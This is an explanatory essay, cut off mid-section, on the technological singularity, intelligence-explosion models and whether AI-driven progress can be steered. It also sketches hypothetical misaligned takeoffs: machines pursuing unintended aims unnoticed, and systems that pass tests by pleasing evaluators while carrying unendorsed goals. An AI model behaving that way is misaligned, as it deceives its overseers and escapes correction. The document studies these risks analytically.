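# A controlled technological singularity: how fast AI-driven progress should go, and whether it can be steered

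## What the singularity hypothesis says, and what a controlled singularity would be

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or control its course. The idea is about seventy years old, and most versions of it attribute this speed to artificial intelligence (AI). Machines that can design better machines would take over the research that human scientists now do, and each generation of machines might arrive sooner than the last. A controlled singularity would be a path on which progress still accelerates greatly, but at a pace people choose and with results that accord with human values. The term is not an established one, and whether such a path is possible depends a good deal on which version of the singularity hypothesis one has in mind.

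### From von Neumann's remark to Kurzweil's book

The word "singularity" comes from Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of Ulam's friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam mentions in passing a conversation about how fast technology and ways of living were changing. The acceleration made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is a poor foundation for a theory, since it is a single sentence and doesn't mention intelligent machines. It has circulated as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary. Just before it, Ulam records a different worry of von Neumann's, that people might one day lose their curiosity about science and turn to other things.

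In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

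Under that proviso, people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so their control would depend on someone having already built it to cooperate. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had already said that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Yet his 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more probable than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. His guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks better now that the leading AI systems are neural networks.

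Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, used von Neumann's word "singularity" for Good's idea. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt in print. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the version people still cite, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that technology was about to create intelligence greater than human. This intelligence might be a computer, a large network together with its users, people working through very intimate computer interfaces, or people whose brains biologists had improved. He based his date mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

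Vinge expected a break with the past by analogy with how humans outpaced other animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can work through "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace humans to roughly the same degree. He therefore described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Von Neumann seemed to him to have ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman intelligence, without which there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

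The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its widest audience. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. His evidence is a trend in which, by his estimate, the rate at which new technical approaches replace old ones doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply a rate by 1,024, so a century of such growth produces roughly a thousand times the progress of the previous one. Kurzweil therefore expected the twenty-first century to hold about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

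Kurzweil's curve gets very steep, but he wrote that its growth rates stay finite, unlike a mathematical singularity such as that of 1/x, which grows past any limit as x approaches zero. The change would look like a rupture to people with unenhanced minds, but he expected humans to merge with their machines and become much smarter in the process. (He quotes Good's argument in the same chapter, but ends the quotation just before the proviso about docility.) He forecast that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a human in conversation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* gave his date for the singularity as around 2045.

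### Three claims under one word

Vinge, Kurzweil and Good predicted different things. Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools. He gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
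| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
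| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a positive feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly | Good, Yudkowsky |

Any of the three can hold without the other two. Suppose that human scientists make discoveries faster and faster because there are more of them and they have better instruments, while AI never comes near to matching them. Change then accelerates in a way forecasters can chart, without an intelligence explosion. Or suppose that technology in general is sluggish, but one laboratory builds a machine that is far cleverer than any person yet cannot improve its own design. Its behavior may well be unpredictable, even though there is no acceleration or explosion. An explosion could also follow decades of stagnation, and its outcome could be foreseeable if the builders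 knew what their machines were aiming at. Similarly, a chess amateur could not predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but could be fairly sure that it would win.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's hardware curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong horizon claim that such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim that progress would by then be far faster than the curve predicts.

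The strong claims, if true, would limit anyone's ability to steer. Nobody could choose the pace if smooth curves fix the dates of future inventions. If the future past a certain point is absolutely unpredictable, people can't aim for a good version of it. An explosion that runs its course in days would leave them only the choice of when to start it. So a controlled singularity requires the first two claims to be false or at least overstated, and the third would make it much harder. There is some reason to think the first is overstated, because Kurzweil himself attributes part of the acceleration to the investment a technology attracts as it becomes more cost-effective, and people decide how much to invest.

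Usage has since shifted towards Good's meaning. Chalmers notes in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, that people now often use the word to mean the intelligence explosion. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used it differently in July 2026. He said that the world was now in the singularity, but described it as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's meaning.

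### The vocabulary of the explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across virtually all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all of it, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence. Speed alone might not be enough to get there. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that only runs much faster "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed would reach a single human insight after the equivalent of a thousand years. A "strongly" superhuman mind would be a better kind of mind, though he admitted it was hard to say what that would be like.

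Muehlhauser (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean how efficiently an agent can shape the world according to its own preferences, across many different domains. The word does not imply wisdom or kindness in these definitions, and Muehlhauser's definition does not specify what the agent prefers. An AI system is aligned if its aims and conduct match what people intend and value. A system can be extremely intelligent and badly misaligned, in which case more intelligence makes things worse.

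Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The name suggests a single program rewriting its own code, but the process could run through a whole industry. It draws on compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI systems and to run experiments on them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* accordingly distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, the technology of chips, and the production of chips. The software loop has the shortest delays, since it only has to wait for developers to train a new model, and the production loop has to wait for new factories. (Whether such a loop speeds up or peters out depends on its growth equation.)

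Takeoff is the period between AI that automates AI research and superintelligence, though many writers start it at roughly human-level AI, which may come earlier or later. Writers also disagree widely about how long it would last. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought the final stage might take days rather than years. At the other extreme, *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow takeoff in which people have fifty years to work with AIs as equals, retest their programming and build institutions for cooperation.

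### Two conditions, one on pace and one on direction

A singularity is controlled if it meets two conditions. The pace condition is that people can slow down or speed up AI progress, and its actual speed results from their decision. The direction condition is that the outcome accords with human values.

A slow takeoff does not necessarily satisfy the pace condition. A chip shortage could stretch a takeoff over decades without anyone choosing it, and a government could deliberately choose a fast takeoff. For simplicity, the two cases considered here are a fast takeoff that nobody can stop and a slow one that people have deliberately held back.

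In the fast takeoff, several companies race one another, AI begins to automate AI research sooner than any of them expected, and superintelligence exists within months. If the leading company's alignment methods happen to work, the machines cure diseases, answer to people, and accept correction. Most people would be glad of this fast and aligned singularity, but nobody controlled its pace, and the good outcome depended on luck. If the methods fail, the machines pursue something their builders never intended, and nobody notices until it is too late to intervene. That singularity is fast and misaligned, so it fails both conditions.

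In the slow takeoff, governments agree on a minimum interval between one level of AI capability and the next, everyone keeps to the agreement, and the transition takes twenty-five years. Researchers examine each generation of AI and find its faults before it helps to build its successor, and the results are what people wanted. This slow and aligned case is a controlled singularity. Society would still be changing very fast, since Kurzweil estimated that twenty-five years would bring a century of progress at the rate of his own day. But the same agreement could end differently. Suppose the researchers test whether AI systems give answers that please the testers, and mistake this for sharing their values. Each generation does well on the tests and passes the flaw on to the next. After twenty-five years, systems with aims that hardly anyone would endorse are running the economy. This case is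 slow and misaligned, even though people set the pace throughout.

So neither condition guarantees the other. They may still be connected in practice, since a slower takeoff leaves more time for testing, but that is an empirical question.

Good clearly recognized the direction condition in 1959 but had no pace condition beyond wanting the machine early. Vinge thought the pace condition could not be met. He argued that progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government were terrified of it, because any country that forbade an advance in automation would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He thought people had some influence over direction, because they would start the process and could partly choose its initial conditions, but he conceded that the right choice may not be clear.

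### Why "optimum rate" needs a maximand

Even if people could choose the pace of AI-driven progress, an "optimum rate" would have no meaning until someone stated what the rate should maximise, and for whom.

Some made-up figures show how the best time to launch a superintelligence depends on the aim. Suppose that a launch today would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure the diseases of old age, and that waiting ten years would cut the danger to 5 per cent. Waiting would raise humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 90 to 95 per cent, so anyone who wants to maximise that chance should wait. But suppose the aim is to help a group of eighty-year-olds, of whom four in ten would live through the next decade without the cure. Each of them would have a 90 per cent chance of living to benefit from a launch today, but only a 38 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.95)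 if it came in ten years. Anyone who wants to maximise their chances should not delay the launch.

Neither calculation contains a mistake. They count different things for different people, and further research on AI would not make them agree. A shared aim would not be enough to settle the question either, since people with the same aim can disagree about the facts. Good also cared about human survival, but he wanted no delay because he believed survival depended on building the machine early.

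## How AI that improves AI could make progress accelerate

Good's argument describes a loop, and whether progress speeds up depends on what happens in each cycle. Suppose a company has AI systems that can do all the work of its research staff, and a fixed stock of chips to run them on. The systems look for better software, which here means everything about an AI system except the hardware, including its architecture, training method, data, tools and prompts. One of them finds a change that halves the computing power each system needs. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, who find further improvements sooner. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so the next improvement takes more work than the last.

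*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to illustrate how these two effects compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing even though the workforce doubles each time. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes six weeks and the third about five, and in the model infinitely many doublings occur within the first eight months. The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is a doubling that takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

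The loop would start with a large workforce. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running a copy of it, so Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a company able to train a leading system could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. By the time AI could automate all AI research, they expected the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guessed that such a workforce might cut that to a month or two. But the first fully capable systems could be much less productive. If they needed thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. A bigger workforce also gives only a one-off gain in speed. For progress to keep accelerating, each round of improvements has to speed up research by more than its growing difficulty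 slows it down.

### From AI to AI++

In 2010, Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of premises, which makes it easier to see where it could fail. He uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, that it will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

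Chalmers bases his case for the arrival of AI partly on evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. The step to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods leave no obvious room for improvement. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but there is no easy way to extend it to create something cleverer, and a more faithful copy of a human brain would not be cleverer than the brain. With programs that learn, however, builders can improve the learning algorithm or train the program for longer. Today's leading systems are of this kind, which supports the premise that AI would lead to AI+.

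The step to AI++ is the hardest to defend. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence multiplies by a hundred within forty-nine generations. But the gains might halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5, and so on. Every machine would still design a better one, yet intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Good's observation that a clever machine could design a cleverer one holds in both cases, so it is not enough by itself to show that an explosion would follow.

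Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this sort, but he expects each gain to lead to a larger one. His example is Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but helped to invent the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing important. The example supports the thesis only weakly, because it compares two people faced with the same undiscovered ideas, whereas the thesis is about whether designers can keep up their gains after their predecessors have found the easy ones. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the growth assumptions as scientifically implausible.

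The argument also needs a way to measure intelligence, and Chalmers concedes that it can fail if the scale is changed, for example by taking logarithms. He offers another version that doesn't rely on a general notion of intelligence. It needs only an ability that helps a system build other systems with more of that ability, and programming might be one. Other abilities would then grow explosively only if they rise along with programming. Chalmers thinks skill in calculation is more likely to keep up than wisdom, so an explosion might produce systems that are excellent at designing AI but no better at judging what to design.

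Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the obstacle most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might choose not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might choose not to build successors. So even in the best-known philosophical defence of the singularity, acceleration depends partly on what people and AI systems decide to do.

### The loop as an equation

The proportionality thesis is hard to test because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. Software is somewhat easier. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far. The usual assumption is that

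S = E^r

where r stands for the returns to research, the number of times S doubles when E doubles. Eth and Davidson count a new capability as a doubling if it adds as much to the output of AI systems as a doubling of efficiency would. Once AI does all the research, the effort per month is proportional to S, and this closes the loop.

To double S, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the AI researchers are twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes twelve months.

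| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for all doublings together | Rise in S after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | × 0.71 | about 41 months | 68-fold |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | × 0.89 | about 110 months | 11-fold |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | × 1 | no limit | 8-fold |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2, 24 | × 1.19 | no limit | 6-fold |

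At r = 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, and S would become infinite at a definite date. This is called hyperbolic growth. Writing the loop as a rate of change gives the same result, because S grows at a rate proportional to S^(2 − 1/r), and the exponent is greater than 1 exactly when r is.

After three years (last column), software has improved 6-fold at r = 0.8, 8-fold at r = 1 and 11-fold at r = 1.2. An observer with noisy measurements could easily confuse a loop that is slowing down with one that will explode a few years later. At r = 2 the difference would be obvious by then, but most of the explosion would already have happened.

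A fizzle can still be fast if the first doubling is quick. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about thirty times better in a bit under a year. They think the most capable systems were improving roughly this fast in 2025, when growing supplies of hardware also helped, but in this case the systems improving could already automate AI research. If r were 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the infinite series of doublings would finish in less than three months.

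Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence if r depended on technology alone. Eth and Davidson suggest two ways people might produce such growth. They could repeatedly restrict research when progress felt too fast and relax the restrictions when it felt too slow, much as governments did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Or they could aim to hold AI progress to a constant exponential rate. A constant rate would satisfy the pace condition of a controlled singularity, though the equation includes no means of enforcing it.

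### What past research suggests about r

People can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because human researchers have been improving software for decades. The research group Epoch AI explains the reasoning in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research that went into them, the returns were strong enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements. Once better algorithms also increase the amount of research being done, the same returns would make progress accelerate.

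Eth and Davidson give the most weight to Epoch's study of computer vision, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data a program needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Algorithms in general typically improve by 28 per cent a year, while the programming workforce grows by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of around 4. Eth and Davidson urge particular caution about this last figure.

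Eth and Davidson then adjust r for what these studies leave out. Better ways of using a trained system multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. These adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4. But past researchers also had growing computing power for their experiments, and some of the progress credited to them may have come from the chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips.

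The final range therefore includes both a clear fizzle and a very fast explosion. The adjustments behind it are also judgements, each about as large as the gap between an r of 1 and an r of 2. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the estimates for computer vision, language models and learning by trial and error also fall on both sides of 1, and the paper attributes much of the uncertainty to poor data on research inputs and outputs. The evidence makes an explosion a serious possibility, but it isn't good enough to show which row of the table to expect.

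Values of r well above 1 would not be unusual for a technology. In earlier work, Davidson estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history, and about 5 for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, between 2006 and 2022. He and Eth think both figures may be too high. To study the software loop alone, Eth and Davidson assume that chips never improve or increase in number. But AI could also speed up the separate loops through chip technology and chip production, so they think an intelligence explosion of some kind is more likely than one in software alone.

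Even with r above 1, the explosion might be short, because r has to fall as software approaches the best that a given stock of chips can run. A sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and only about 20 per cent that they would fit in more than ten. These are guesses by researchers who take the explosion seriously, and they expect it to be limited.

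### The same loop in models of the economy

Economists had studied this kind of feedback long before AI could do any research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces several recent models of AI research back to one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It assumes that technology, A, improves at a rate proportional to

L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the output. The exponent β is greater than zero, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

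With a constant number of researchers, technology in this model grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones attributed past steady growth to the rising number of people. If AI systems do the research, however, the number of researchers is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Substituting this for L makes technology improve at a rate proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), as long as the supply of chips stays the same. The exponent is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so the model explodes if extra researchers help more than the exhaustion of ideas hurts. If researchers never duplicate work, λ is 1 and r is 1/β. The economists' condition is the same as an r above 1, but it shows that r might be low either because researchers duplicate work or because ideas become harder to find.

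Research in one industry also helps others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of sectors in which discoveries and automation in each make research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop. Growth explodes if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, so AI software need not have an r above 1 on its own. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in their model if automation advances fast enough. The six-year figure depends on the assumed trends, and the singularity is again an infinity in the equations. Still, the simulation suggests that modest automation outside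 the software industry could matter a good deal.

Trammell and Korinek look at ordinary production as well as research. If machines could do all production work, including making more machines, economic growth would rise dramatically in nearly every version of the models they review. Workers would receive a much smaller share of income, though their wages could rise or fall. Automating research would speed up this change but may not be enough to cause it. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin inside a few companies while the wider economy still grew at roughly its usual rate, and anyone relying on economic statistics for a warning might get it late.

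### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Some evidence for such feedback comes from long before computers. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in a 1993 study of the past million years that population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. One explanation is that more people have more ideas, which lead to better technology, which can support more people. Kremer's equations for this loop gave hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity.

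In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a hyperbolic curve for world population in *Science*, in a paper called *Doomsday*. As Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted an equation to twenty-four estimates of world population between the first century and 1958. In the equation, the population N grows at a rate proportional to N^(1 + k), and the best value of k was about 1. When k is 1, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The fitted curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

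Von Foerster did not expect this to happen. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, published the same year as the paper, describes the equation as an attention-getting illustration, but also repeats his remark that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be squeezed to death. The day he chose was reportedly a joke. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, it was his own birthday, and his serious purpose seems to have been to argue for some social control over population growth.

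The curve held up for longer than its critics might have expected. Umpleby's list of follow-ups in *Science* includes a 1987 article titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. Population later diverged from the curve, around 2000 according to *End of the world in 2026?*, an article on a physics blog.

The formula gave a population of 2.7 billion for 1960. If k is exactly 1, a curve through that point rises to about 6.7 billion in 2000, 26 billion in 2020, and nearly 1.8 trillion in early October 2026, five weeks before it reaches infinity. The actual population is a little over 8 billion.

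The equation contained nothing about why people have children, so it could not reflect that they had begun to have fewer. According to *1960* (Alexander, 2019), population growth slowed in the 1960s and broke the loop, because technology no longer made the supply of potential researchers grow faster. The total still looked right at first, and took more than thirty years to fall below the curve. An infinity in a fitted curve is therefore best read as a warning that something left out of the equation has to take over before that date. The fit does not show what that will be or when it will happen.

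The date when the curve reaches infinity is less certain than it looks. According to the physics blog, a curve with k = 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well, so a small change in the exponent moves the date by more than seventy years. Estimates of r for AI software come from much shorter records, so a singularity date based on them would deserve at least as much suspicion.

This doesn't rule out an explosion driven by AI. Alexander points out that AI could turn money into researchers, which would replace the link that broke when population growth slowed in richer societies. Two thousand years of population data are some evidence that a feedback loop through ideas can keep accelerating for a long time, though they also show how one missing link can stop the acceleration.

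### Why each trip round the loop takes time

A more general reason to doubt the infinity is that an equation for a continuous rate of change treats every tiny improvement as if it helped with the next one immediately. Real improvements arrive in steps, since someone has to design, build and test a new system before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

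If each trip around the improvement loop takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many trips fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total at that date is finite however large the gains become. For example, if every trip takes the same time and each system adds the square of its own capability, capability grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. The same rule in a continuous equation would produce a singularity, with capability reaching infinity at a finite date. If the trips shorten quickly enough, even the same small gain each time adds up to infinity by a finite date.

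Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. It depends entirely on each improvement taking less time than the last. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are AI systems running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many. But faster designers still have to wait for a factory to make the chips. Ord's examples of how long improvements take range from decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing method, through months for a better way of training a model, to seconds for a change in the tools around it. The quickest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of an AI system, so he expects them to run out unless the slower kinds continue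 too.

Ord finds it more plausible that progress will pass through a sequence of phases than that it will accelerate to infinity. In the first phase, progress is exponential, at a rate human researchers can sustain. In the second, AI takes over more of the work, so the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time is about as short as it can be, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and later it levels off. During the second phase, a hyperbolic curve might fit the data very well.

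Forecasters would have trouble telling the phases apart as they happened. A few years of rising growth rates cannot prove that an explosion is coming, because later growth depends on how far the loop can shorten and how the returns change at levels nobody has reached. The choice of scale can also mislead. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual rating scale, but their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially.

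Ord warns that the process is not necessarily safe or manageable just because it never reaches infinity. If automation made AI research ten times faster, with no further speedup, each year would still bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

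## What limits the acceleration, and how strong it is so far

The equation for the loop omits all delays. It assumes that AI researchers do all the work, that they always have enough chips for their experiments, and that r stays constant as the software improves. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks such assumptions would fail in real research long before machines far surpassed people.

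Thorstad argues against a strong version of the singularity hypothesis, in which machines improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they exceed people by several orders of magnitude. In Bostrom's model, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad's first premise is that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing such growth is physically possible isn't enough. His other premises are that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, that resources and the laws of physics set limits, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

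The first premise needs more evidence when the claimed explosion is larger. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term to mean AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. (The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.) An explosion of that size could end long before anything grew a thousandfold. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may do little harm to research that goes only slightly beyond present knowledge. His argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that machines will surpass people as far as people surpass mice than against the claim that AI will make three years of progress in one.

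### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. His main example for computing is a study by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues of Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacities about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the doublings only by spending far more on research. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself.

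All of this is consistent with an r well above 1. Over those forty-three years, chips went through about twenty-one doublings, while research effort rose about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. An explosion requires only that the research staff grows faster than its productivity falls, and that would have happened if chips had been able to do chip research. The estimate is crude, and it credits researchers with gains that also took enormous factories, but the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find gives no reason to think r is below 1.

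Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long a high r would last. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the very start of computing, and that one favorable part of a curve doesn't show what the rest looks like. This matters for Chan and colleagues, who take central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from Epoch's uncertain estimates for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. By the equation S = E^r, a tenfold speed-up takes seven doublings of software when r is 1.9, and twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement, when r is 1.2. r would have to hold up throughout, and nobody has data on whether it would.

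### Experiments that need chips

The equation also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research, or at least some fixed proportion more. But AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. A million researchers with only enough chips for ten experiments might learn little more than a thousand researchers with the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quantify this worry with the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which companies raise their computing per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing. If σ is above 1, researchers and computing are substitutes, and extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and with a fixed stock of chips, research effort has a ceiling that no number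 of AI researchers can lift. Progress could still explode if each discovery made the next one easier, but then human researchers alone could have set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the staff numbers, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and two versions of the model gave different answers. One version counts raw computing power, and the other counts how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a company could afford.

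| Data used | σ, counting raw computing power | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind alone | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Other way of pricing computing | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate is −0.10. Negative values make no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

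The two versions give different results because of how prices changed. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought much more of it per researcher, as if they were replacing researchers with computing. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of one experiment at nearly their scale rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for such experiments anyway, as if they could not do without them.

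Neither answer deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch has since estimated that OpenAI put about 90 per cent of its 2024 research computing into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. In the last row of the table, even the first version comes out slightly on the side of complements.

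How much a fixed stock of chips limits the acceleration depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If lessons from runs a thousand times smaller carried over, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, and that AI researchers might get better at it. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that better algorithms have cut the cost of training 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas help only in ever bigger models, researchers with a fixed stock of chips will eventually be unable to use them. But the difference may have arisen because researchers knew that bigger models were coming and looked for ideas that suited them. With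 a fixed stock of chips, they would look for other ideas.

### Tasks that stay slow

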